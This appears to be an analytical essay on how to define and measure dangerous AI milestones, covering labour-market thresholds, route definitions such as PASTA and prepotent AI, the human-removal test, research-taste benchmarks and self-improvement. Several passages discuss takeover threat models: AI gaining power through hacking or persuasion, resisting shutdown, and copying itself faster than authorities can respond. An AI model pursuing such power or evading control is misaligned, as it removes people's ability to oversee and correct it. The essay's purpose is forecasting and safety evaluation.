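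These measurements take a lot of expert time. Experts needed more than an hour for each GDPval comparison and agreed with one another only 71% of the time. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a malformed 3D model, and a judge would have to open the model in the right software to notice the flaw. METR's time horizons don't work for the Remote Labor Index either, because success on its projects doesn't fall as the human completion time rises.

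### Work that AI does more cheaply

Cost depends on checking as well as on ability. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled an expert who tries the AI first and does the task personally if the result is unsatisfactory. In simplified form, with a single attempt and ignoring the price of the AI, the expected time is

$$T = r + (1 - p)\,h$$

where *h* is the time the expert needs alone, *r* is the time needed to review the AI's attempt, and *p* is the chance that the attempt is good enough. If the task takes seven hours and the review takes one, the AI saves time whenever *p* is above one in seven. At *p* = 0.5 the expected time is 4.5 hours. AI can therefore cut the cost of work well before it could do most of that work alone, so the second date may come before the first. A definition has to specify whether savings by a person with an AI assistant count.

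For projects that AI completes on its own, Mazeika and colleagues defined "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of all 240 projects if clients always used the cheapest method that works:

$$\text{autoflation} = 1 - \frac{\sum \min(H, A)}{\sum H}$$

*H* is what the freelancer charged, and *A* is the cost of the cheapest successful AI attempt, which counts as infinite if every attempt failed. Suppose two projects are priced at $1,000 and $200, and AI can do only the smaller one, for $50. AI has then automated half the projects but cut the total cost by only 12.5%. Even this overstates the saving, because the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out that they failed.

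Prices matter at the current level of ability. The median project on the index cost $200, so a model that spent its full $150 allowance would save little on it. A price cut could also push AI past a cost-based threshold overnight, with no change in what any system can do.

### Work that AI has taken over

The third reading gives a very different picture of late 2026. In the World Bank's enterprise surveys, 42.7% of US firms and 23.4% of formal Indian firms use some form of AI. The figure is 78% in an international survey of executives, but those executives reported almost no net effect on employment over three years, according to Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*. The executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Adoption figures are a poor substitute for a labour threshold because a firm can use AI without replacing anybody.

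Employers have also been bad at predicting the effect. About a year ago, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, but only 14% in this year's survey reported that it had (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*). US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, its lowest level since January 2025 (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*).

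Early evidence suggests the freelance market is changing. *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand was shifting between services and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but the finding fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people move to new work as AI takes on the old.

If "most" means half, AI could cross the line on the Remote Labor Index within months. By the employment figures it has hardly started.

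### Whether danger would show in the economy first

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued against economic measures in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He argued that the key date for preventing a catastrophe is the point of no return, after which people can do little to change the outcome. This point could come before economic growth speeds up. GDP counts what an economy produces for sale or public use, but an AI system could gain a decisive advantage through research, hacking or persuasion without first raising output much.

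AI might do the work of a huge research team with little effect on economic statistics. Suppose a company's AI did the work of 10,000 researchers who would each have cost $300,000 a year. That work would be worth $3 billion a year, about a hundredth of one percent of US GDP. If the company had never employed those researchers, no jobs would disappear either.

Narayanan and Kapoor see much less reason to expect a sudden shift in power. They expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity did, because firms have to develop products, train workers and reorganise. They distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people allow the system to do. Businesses have strong reasons not to deploy AI without oversight, and regulation can give them more. If AI can gain power only through slow adoption, labour statistics should be a fair guide to its impact and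 would change gradually enough for governments to respond.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't recommend labour thresholds, however. They call it a "category error" to test an isolated system against the charter's definition, which describes the state of the world. For example, no AI can outperform a medical researcher if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. They also argue that definitions based on impact have little practical use because they don't let anyone predict where diffusion will end.

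The figures for late 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of diffusion. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while employment barely changed. But Kokotajlo has the better argument about warning. Slow diffusion makes labour statistics a worse warning sign, because it lengthens the time between a new ability and any visible effect on jobs. The underlying disagreement is about whether AI needs wide adoption to become dangerous. Unreleased models breached Hugging Face, which is evidence that at least some harm doesn't depend on wide adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that they could be wrong about self-improving AI, and they want early-warning systems for it, which they say AGI definitions don't provide.

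### What labour thresholds do well

Labour thresholds track a consequence that people care about and that is already measured. Statistical agencies publish employment, hours and wages without access to any AI company's models, and no developer can train a model to game the unemployment rate. A government could reasonably use these figures to trigger retraining or more generous unemployment benefits, since much of that help goes to people who have already lost work.

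Such a rule would still have to separate the effects of AI from other influences on the labour market. In November 2026 US payrolls shrank by 6,000 while unemployment fell, and Berger treated the payroll figure as ordinary monthly noise. A trigger based on one month's job losses would produce false alarms, and waiting for a clear trend would delay it even further.

Narrower labour thresholds can give earlier warning. Anthropic formerly used one for AI research, which a system would meet if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. The human-removal test, which estimates how far a field's output would fall if everyone in it stopped work, can also be limited to AI research. Both measure the replacement of AI researchers, which could speed up all later progress and might happen years before any effect appears in national employment figures.

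## Definitions that name a route

A route definition names the steps towards a large effect on the world, whereas an outcome definition names only the effect. The best-known outcome definition is that of *transformative AI*, which is AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Carlsmith (2021) chose not to use this term in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* because it describes the result of powerful AI rather than the cause of that result.

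Whether AI counts as transformative also depends on the world around it. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* gives the example of a 2025 model that could have set off a transformative change and a 2026 model that did. It's unclear whether the earlier model was transformative, although anyone worried about safety would have wanted to know about it in 2025. The historical comparison is also loose. One critic pointed out that the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840 but about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so ordinary software could already be said to have contributed to a bigger change than the industrial revolution.

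### Five proposals

Holden Karnofsky proposed PASTA in 2021, partly to avoid arguments about general intelligence. A PASTA system, or a collection of them, could do essentially everything that people now do to speed up science and technology. One AI might write papers, another might check them for errors, and a third might assign the work. Karnofsky focused on this ability because the number of human minds limits the pace of invention. Anyone with enough computers could copy AI researchers, and if the copies found cheaper ways to run more of themselves, the extra copies would find further improvements. The definition requires the ability to make discoveries, and this self-improvement is a likely consequence. It doesn't require the systems to control factories beyond what research needs, or to have goals of their own.

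The words "speed up" are vague, as a reader complained under one of Karnofsky's later posts. They could mean a marginal gain or progress many times faster than today's. The reader added that computers already do most of the calculating and drawing that scientists once did by hand, and that going from 90% to 99% automation could take years at ordinary rates of growth. Karnofsky admitted that "transformative AI" was too vague to hand to expert forecasters, but believed that *some* degree of automation would make science faster than it has ever been. He may well be right, but that doesn't help an evaluator decide whether this year's model has reached that degree. Karnofsky also doubted that PASTA would feel close until shortly before it arrived, a serious drawback in a definition meant to give warning.

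A year before PASTA, Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, defined *prepotent AI* by the outcome of its route. Deploying a prepotent system would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. A system might do this by outdoing the world's best scientists and engineers combined, by copying itself too quickly for people to intervene, or by manipulating nations into giving up their resources. It wouldn't need general intelligence, just as a virus can kill a far more intelligent organism if it gets past the immune system. The definition therefore requires neither scientific discovery nor recursive self-improvement, and it deliberately avoids assuming that the system has goals.

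It's very hard to establish in advance that nobody could stop a system, and a failed attempt to stop it would prove this too late. The condition about agreement also excludes some dangerous cases. A system that people could stop if they all cooperated isn't prepotent, even if they would never manage to cooperate. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that humanity might be able to prevent its own extinction at every point and still fail to do so, but they mostly set such cases aside.

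Carlsmith's definition starts nearer the beginning of the route and has three parts:

- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best people at tasks that bring significant power "in today's world", such as research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning* means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness* means that this model is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining power, for example what would happen if the system tried to stop people from switching it off.

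AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but doesn't meet the definition, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't meet it either, unless it is planning in order to achieve its own objectives.

Research is only one of the abilities that would meet Carlsmith's capability condition, and the definition doesn't require recursion or control of factories. The later steps, from the incentives to build such systems to the loss of human control, are premises in a separate argument. This separation is sensible because a definition that included the catastrophe couldn't be used to warn of it. But it also means a system can meet the definition without being much of a threat, which Carlsmith accepted. He preferred a threshold that every dangerous system would meet over one that would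 guarantee danger, and he doubted that any threshold could do both.

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (Bensinger, 2023) defines *STEM-level AGI* as AI with the "basic mental machinery" for human-level reasoning about all the hard sciences. A reader asked which humans it had to match, what the machinery was, and whether the definition covered running experiments. Bensinger tentatively suggested the top 5% of Americans with science doctorates as the comparison, didn't know what the machinery was, and meant to include experiments and physical tools.

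Bensinger offered a thought experiment as a rough guide. A million chimpanzees with billions of years to work would probably never build a superintelligence, whereas human scientists eventually would. An AI that could also build one, given enough time, data and equipment, is probably in the dangerous range, even if it never does. Nobody could run this test. One of Bensinger's footnotes gives an alternative definition, which requires AI to match smart scientists across all the work of one hard science. This is more practical because evaluators can at least list that work.

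The researcher Steven Byrnes describes an agent, or a team of agents, that takes initiative, changes its plans when they fail, and invents new science and technology by itself. Byrnes's main point is that copies of a single AI design could learn every job and run the whole economy, including its physical work, much as people learn new jobs. A person can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, with much the same brain as people had 100,000 years ago, while teaching an AI to drive takes dozens of experts several years. When a reader took this kind of learning for recursive self-improvement, Byrnes disagreed, because a person who spends a few months learning a new job isn't recursively self-improving.

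Byrnes vividly describes the end of the route, but his description is less useful as a warning, because a system that could build a civilisation from scratch would have become dangerous well before it reached that point.

| Definition | Discovery | Recursion | Physical control | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Required | Likely to follow | Only what research needs | Not required |
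| Prepotent AI | One way to qualify | Not required | Must transform the Earth, by any means | Not required |
| Carlsmith's systems | One way to qualify | Not required | Not required | Must pursue objectives |
| STEM-level AGI | Required | A measure of ability | Running experiments | Argued for separately |
| Byrnes's AGI | Required | Not required | Must be able to learn physical jobs | Must take initiative |

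### What else the definition has to specify

Two people could agree on the links and still disagree about whether a given system meets the definition, partly because most systems will have some help from people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss AI systems that a thousand unskilled people keep running, wearing head cameras and taking the AI's directions through earpieces. Cotra expects weaker milestones like this one to matter more for policy than *self-sufficient AI*, which could maintain and copy itself without people. Lee thinks tens of millions of people would be necessary, because machines can do 99% of many tasks but someone still has to be on site for the remaining 1%, for example at a mine in Chile.

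The number of people involved is a poor measure of how much control they have. The thousand people with earpieces do essential work but make no decisions. Bensinger similarly argued that people who pass messages between the parts of a system or do its physical work can take part in every step without understanding where the steps lead. A rule should therefore depend on which decisions people make and whether they know enough to decide differently. Under such a rule, having an employee approve each research question with a click would not change how the system is classified.

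The definition also has to specify the conditions in which the AI operates. An AI that can break into most of today's computers has a great deal of power, but the same AI might have very little after several years of better security. Carlsmith recognised that the power an ability gives an AI can change as technology and society change. That power can also increase, for example if automated laboratories become easy to rent. Evaluators would therefore need to reassess old models from time to time. Critch and Krueger allow for this by counting it as a new deployment when a system already in use becomes prepotent.

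Speed matters only in relation to how quickly people can respond. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 about machines that act so fast, and so irrevocably, that people can't intervene in time. Suppose the number of copies of a system doubles every *d* days and the authorities need *τ* days to act. By then the number of copies will have grown by a factor of

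$$G = 2^{\tau/d}$$

If the authorities' response takes 90 days, copies that double every week will be about 7,400 times as numerous by the end, while copies that double once a year will have increased by only 19%. The authorities could contain only the slower system, even if both had the same score on every test of ability.

Like a labour threshold, a route definition can refer to what a system could do or to what it is doing. PASTA, STEM-level AGI and Carlsmith's definition are about what systems could do. Whether AI counts as self-sufficient depends partly on deployment, so AI that could run every power station might not count while people still run them. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called this "a feature rather than a bug", because AI companies and their suppliers will race to automate as soon as the technology allows. That is reasonable for forecasting, but a safety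 rule has to apply before deployment.

### The human-removal test

Cotra's human-removal test, set out in another article in Planned Obsolescence, is based on how much a field's output would fall if all its people stopped work. This replaces the vague idea of speeding up research with a quantity that people could in principle measure. *Y*(*P*, *A*) is the field's output with its people *P* and its AI systems or other machines *A*, and a zero replaces whichever is absent. In the invented example below, a field produces 100 units with both and 20 with people alone.

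| Grade | Condition | Output the AI would need on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *Y*(0, *A*) > 0 | Anything above 0 |
| Parity | *Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*P*, 0) | More than 20 |
| Supremacy | *Y*(0, *A*) > *Y*(*P*, *A*) | More than 100 |

AI reaches adequacy when output would no longer fall to zero without people, parity when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left.

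Farming hasn't reached even adequacy. Farmers have far more machinery than in the year 1000, but if everybody stopped farming, the tractors would stand still and output would fall by 100%, as it would have then. Taking away the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

In chess, however, AI has reached supremacy. For anyone who wants to win as many games as possible per dollar, a human partner only adds expense. A human-computer team can still draw against a computer, but only if the person defers to the machine on every move.

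Parity is a lower bar than its name suggests. If farm machines could produce a tenth of today's harvest by themselves, they would already have reached parity, because people without machines would produce less than that. A field could even reach parity without any improvement in AI, if its workers gradually forgot how to work without it. Cotra's definition of fully automated AI research is stricter. The leading AI company would have to be able to dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress on relevant benchmarks. The 25% threshold is specific, though Cotra calls it arbitrary. In the example above, the AI would have to produce more than 75 units alone.

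Adequacy would give the earliest warning of any grade, but AI may reach it without anyone noticing, as Cotra concedes. AI that could only just do research alone would do it far worse than people and AI together, so no company would hand over the work to find out, and companies have less commercial reason to test for adequacy than for any other grade. In 2026, Cotra guessed that agents working alone would get "catastrophically stuck" and that progress would stop within weeks, but wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy.

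Evaluators could create the situation by giving a group of agents a fixed supply of computers and a research problem, then keeping people away. Cotra expects the agents to get stuck within a few weeks, so the trial would have to last longer than that. Even then, a small group might fail where tens of thousands of agents would make slow progress.

Removing people also removes what they know. In the debate with Cotra, Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. If capable newcomers would also fail, a fall in output may show only that nobody has passed on the knowledge, rather than that AI lacks ability. Evaluators could distinguish these explanations by replacing the staff with AI in one trial and with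 capable newcomers in another.

### Testing the links separately

Naming a route helps evaluators because they can divide it into links and test each one separately. They can test whether a model chooses good research questions long before any model can run a factory, and they can give each link to a team that understands it. If every link is necessary, a clear failure at one of them rules out the whole route for now. This reasoning doesn't work for prepotent AI, because a system that is very bad at research might still copy itself too quickly or manipulate people. It also doesn't work if people supply the missing link themselves.

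Passing each test separately is much weaker evidence that a system can complete the chain. Suppose a route has ten steps, and a system has a 90% chance of success at each, independently of the others. If a single failure ends the attempt, the chance of completing the route is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

Now suppose the system notices every failure and can try each failed step once more. Its chance of completing each step rises to 99%, and its chance of completing the whole route to about 90%. Tests that allow one attempt at each step would give it the same score as before, because they don't measure whether a system notices its own mistakes.

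*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that models from early 2026 completed software projects that looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, given some initial guidance and occasional reminders. Such tasks are easy to check, so an AI can write its own tests and keep changing the program until it passes them. Bad decisions along the way usually don't ruin the project. On a hard AI research task, the same set-up made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. It was poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments.

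These were one researcher's informal trials, and today's models are considerably stronger, but the researcher thought models' judgement was improving much more slowly than their general ability to carry out tasks on their own. Redwood Research expected that very strong performance on easily checked software alone would speed up AI research only moderately before another part of the work held it back.

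Separate tests also miss how each link depends on the earlier ones. Evaluators usually supply a sensible question when they test experimental design, and usable data when they test data analysis. A system that follows the whole route has to work with its own question and data, including any mistakes it made earlier. This may be why Cotra suspected that current agents had all the necessary ingredients but still expected them to get stuck.

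The number of links a system passes is therefore a poor measure of how close it is to danger. Bensinger quotes an argument that someone who is 90% of the way to working out how microscopic machines would behave can't build machines with 90% of the intended effect. Similarly, a system that passes nine tests out of ten may be unable to do anything dangerous. But the remaining step could also come quickly, and the system would then be able to complete the whole route.

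Evaluators can't safely test the entire route, because a system that completed it would have done the harm. They can test consecutive steps together, for example by having a system choose a research question and then spend several weeks on it. This shows whether the system can use its own results and recover from its own mistakes, but it takes far more resources than testing the steps separately and won't reveal failures that appear only over longer stretches of the route.

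## The first link: discovery that AI directs itself

In self-directed discovery, an AI chooses which questions to study and which experiments to run, then runs them. The best-known route starts here because an AI that waits for people to set its agenda can't move faster than they do. As of late 2026, AI can do most research steps alone in some fields, but there is little public evidence that it chooses good questions.

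### Six steps

Suppose a research group wants a small language model to learn more from the same amount of text.

| Step | In the example | What AI does alone in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Deciding that this problem is worth months of work | Little that anyone has shown in public |
| Forming a hypothesis | Guessing that the order of the documents matters | A good deal in mathematics; in machine learning, mostly new combinations of known ideas |
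| Designing a test | Planning to train on two different orders | Expert-level work when there is a clear score to improve |
| Running it | Writing the code and training the models | Nearly everything that happens on a computer |
| Judging the result | Deciding whether a small gain is real or noise | Reliable when a program can check the answer, less so otherwise |
| Choosing what comes next | Trying a third order, or dropping the idea | Good within a set problem, unproven between problems |

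The last step can be small or large. An AI that tries a third order is still working on the group's problem, but one that drops the problem and starts studying why models forget is setting its own research agenda.

### Two results from November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

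Alpöge chose the opening strategy and the problem, a private ambition since student days. An older argument proves a close relative of the hypothesis, but one of its ingredients has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge had a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and steered the work towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. There, Alpöge and Claude tried to imitate the missing ingredient with a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Claude proposed the length of the chain, √*X* for a sum over numbers up to *X*. For numbers up to a million, the chain would have a thousand lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

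From then on Claude led. Alpöge admits to having little mastery of some of the mathematics and released the proof before fully understanding it. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", Alpöge wrote (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). In the six steps, a person supplied the question and the first hypothesis, and the model took over more and more of the rest within about six weeks.

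Three days later Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. Researchers normally gain from claiming ideas as their own, so their account is fairly believable.

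### Who directed the work

Nobody could have learned any of this from the finished results. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that four machine checks of the Lean proof, covering all 175,187 files, finished without an error. The checks would have given the same result whether Alpöge had dictated every idea or typed a single sentence. Reading the proof for clues isn't practical either. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, drafted with the help of three AI systems, still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. Even Alpöge's published timeline of the work came from Claude.

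The human role was different in an earlier result on the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic's account, Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Cunningham and Rush (2026) quoted this account in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, an August note for METR, and warned that a simple prompt can hide expertise that people used in choosing the problem, training the model or checking the answer.

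When AI solves a famous problem, it is especially easy to overlook that people had already chosen the question. Mathematicians have agreed for over a century that the Riemann hypothesis is worth proving, so neither Alpöge nor Claude needed any judgement to see that. Solving such a problem is excellent evidence that AI can form and pursue hypotheses, but it is almost no evidence about whether AI can find a good problem nobody has pointed out.

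We can learn more about the middle steps from the volume of AI mathematics. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) mention in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that OpenAI generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many of them with proofs in Lean. People can't have steered each one closely, though somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

### TasteVal: choosing experiments

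Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested all of these skills except picking problems. They wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data, and kept the details secret so that solutions couldn't leak into training.

The model under test plays the researcher and can only describe experiments in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, writes the programs, runs them on one H100 processor and reports the results. The researcher keeps designing experiments based on those results until it has used 40 hours of processor time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits but without AI help in designing experiments. The best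 human attempt at each task became the baseline.

The main measure is a compute multiplier,

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s)}{C_{\text{model}}(s)}$$

where *C*(*s*) is the processor time needed to reach score *s*. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so *s* is the lower of the two final scores, and the weaker run counts as having used its whole budget. If an expert finishes at a score that the model had already reached after 20 of its 40 hours, *M* is 2.

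Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. But the multiplier is a geometric average, which hides large differences between tasks. A model that was ten times as efficient as the experts on one task and half as efficient on another would have a multiplier of about 2.2 across the two.

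The quality of the final results, regardless of time taken, doubled only every 14.6 months and didn't accelerate. Recent models have mainly become faster at reaching the results a good expert reaches. The humans with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical experiments and later ignored any gain smaller than that, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for this variation.

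Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas by having a model compare 540 of the AI systems' submissions with the published literature. None had an entirely new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so this result doesn't show that AI can't invent anything. Of the human submissions, 72% combined known parts, 20% tuned a standard recipe and 8% modified a known part. Forty hours on one processor probably rewards careful tuning more than invention.

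### TASTE: judging proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often a model prefers the same AI safety research proposal as experienced researchers do, which is closer to choosing a question.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. At first they agreed only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals that, after discussion, a researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would agree on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

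The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model was clearly better than chance. In a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and a third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it (Wang 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). That same month, Khanna, Putterman and Song credited GPT-6.2 Astra with the main ideas behind their algorithm.

With 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little. The models also failed partly because of how they interpreted the task. The rubric called for a judgement of overall quality, but they kept favouring the proposal that better answered its question. Fable 5 scored 69% when the two proposals came from different questions, which, given its overall score of 60%, implies that it agreed with the researchers on only about a quarter of the pairs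 that shared a question. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but is bad at working out what the user wanted.

The researchers also judged quickly, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, before the discussions. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The criticism is fair, and it makes 77% a doubtful standard for good judgement.

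### Why the two tests disagree

A model in TasteVal can start with a mediocre idea, see its score and try something better, dozens of times if necessary. In TASTE, it has to judge which of two projects is better before anyone has done either. Jaffe and Sherburn have some evidence that feedback matters. When they hid the scoring method on four of their tasks, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts had worked with the scores visible, which put the models at a disadvantage.

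Another difference is that TasteVal scores models against experimental results, whereas TASTE scores them against researchers' opinions. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks in TASTE whenever it was right and they were wrong. That probably explains little of the current gap, since today's models also change their answers by up to 25 percentage points when the order of the two proposals is swapped.

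The results are compatible if models are good at searching for answers within a problem but poor at deciding which problems are worth working on. Redwood Research's informal trials in early 2026 suggested the same. But TASTE covers a single field with a small sample, so the evidence that models choose problems poorly is much weaker than the evidence that they search well.

The weakness may not last. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a way to train models on the research community's reactions to ideas, so that they judge and propose ideas with more impact. Jaffe and Sherburn note that the leading companies may not yet be training models directly to choose good experiments. If the rapid gains in TasteVal are a by-product of general progress, deliberate training might speed them up.

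### Whether discoveries are arriving faster

If AI were directing a lot of good research, discoveries should be arriving faster. Cunningham and Rush collected public records in three areas to test this.

In security, the disclosure of vulnerabilities had sped up sharply. The developers of cURL, a common tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 in 2026 by 24 June. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 in 2025 to 39 in 2026 by early August. In one database, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in half a year, but the number that attackers were known to have exploited rose by only 10%.

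Mathematics had probably sped up, but this was harder to measure. Monthly submissions in combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, although more papers needn't mean more discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers on the server didn't seem to contain more figures, tables or theorems than before. Cunningham and Rush also checked five well-known lists of open problems and found that people had solved three of the problems with AI in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, to which Alpöge and Claude had found a counterexample. The Riemann hypothesis is on several of those lists, so the August count is already out of date.

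Progress in algorithms showed no clear acceleration across seven records. These included the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the chess program Stockfish, which has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013.

In security, the question is always whether a program has a vulnerability, and a working attack proves that it does. To find vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic essentially asked it to find one in a given program. AI can therefore speed up this field enormously without choosing any questions. But speed records for algorithms also have a fixed question and are easy to check, so this can't fully explain why discovery appears to have sped up more in security. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities, that some problems may suit AI better, and that AI companies may be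 keeping their algorithmic discoveries secret. Secrecy is the most worrying possibility for anyone relying on public records as a warning, and it's a reason to measure acceleration inside companies, as METR has done at Anthropic.

### General relativity from 1911

Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a much harder test, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Researchers would train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915.

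A success would be very strong evidence that AI can form deep hypotheses. It would be weaker evidence that AI can choose questions, because physicists and astronomers had already posed much of the question by 1911. Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and had predicted that gravity bends light. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. If the evaluators asked for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity, they would be choosing the question for the AI. To test whether it can choose the question itself, they would have to give it only the library and the computers.

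The test is also hard to run. Every current model was trained on text about Einstein, so evaluators would have to train a new one without it, and a single misdated textbook could spoil the result. The new model would have far less text to learn from than today's models do, so a failure might reflect the lack of training data rather than poor reasoning. Failure wouldn't be reassuring either, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too, and an AI could direct thousands of useful research projects without matching Einstein.

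Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, ran a more modest experiment of the same type. They gave AI agents the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared the agents' proposals with what researchers published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals from six models, the agents matched the broad directions of research but were far behind on concrete approaches. The test is easy to repeat every year and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a proposal. However, it rewards proposals for resembling what most researchers publish, and a proposal for general relativity would have had little in common with most physics papers of 1912.

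### Early signs and a standard for self-direction

| Sign | When it appears | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Models choose experiments well on set problems | Early, and already visible | Anyone with access to the model |
| Models pick out the better research proposals | Early, and not yet clearly visible | Anyone, but with a noisy standard |
| AI chooses a growing share of a company's research questions | As the link forms | Only the company |
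| Public discoveries speed up | Late | Anyone, but only for published work |

Outsiders can afford to test for the first sign. At $282 a run, the 42 runs of Opus 5.5 in TasteVal cost about $12,000. The human baseline cost around $220,000 if each expert made one attempt, but evaluators can reuse it until the tasks become too easy for models. Tests of proposals mainly need to be larger. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals with reviewers' soundness ratings, and a sample twelve times the size of TASTE's would have less than a third of the random error. However, outsiders can test only the models that companies let them use, and the strongest ones may still be internal.

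The third sign is the most direct, but a company could hide it by having an employee approve every research question. A better measure is how often the employee's decision changes what happens. If the employee accepts 98 of the 100 questions an AI proposes, and the results are no worse when nobody reviews them, the AI is directing the research.

Evaluators could test whether an AI can direct its own research by giving it a field and a computing budget but no question. The AI would list twenty questions and choose five. Experts would choose another five from the same list, and the evaluators would draw five at random. The AI would then work on all the selected questions, and judges would rate the results without knowing who had chosen each question. If the AI's choices did about as well as the experts' and clearly better than the random ones, it would have shown that it can choose questions.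 It would then have to keep doing so for several rounds, using its own earlier results.

By this standard, the Riemann proof wasn't self-directed, because a person chose the problem and the opening strategy. A minor theorem would count for more if Claude had thought of the question, answered it and gone on to a better question.

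## The second link: AI that improves AI

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

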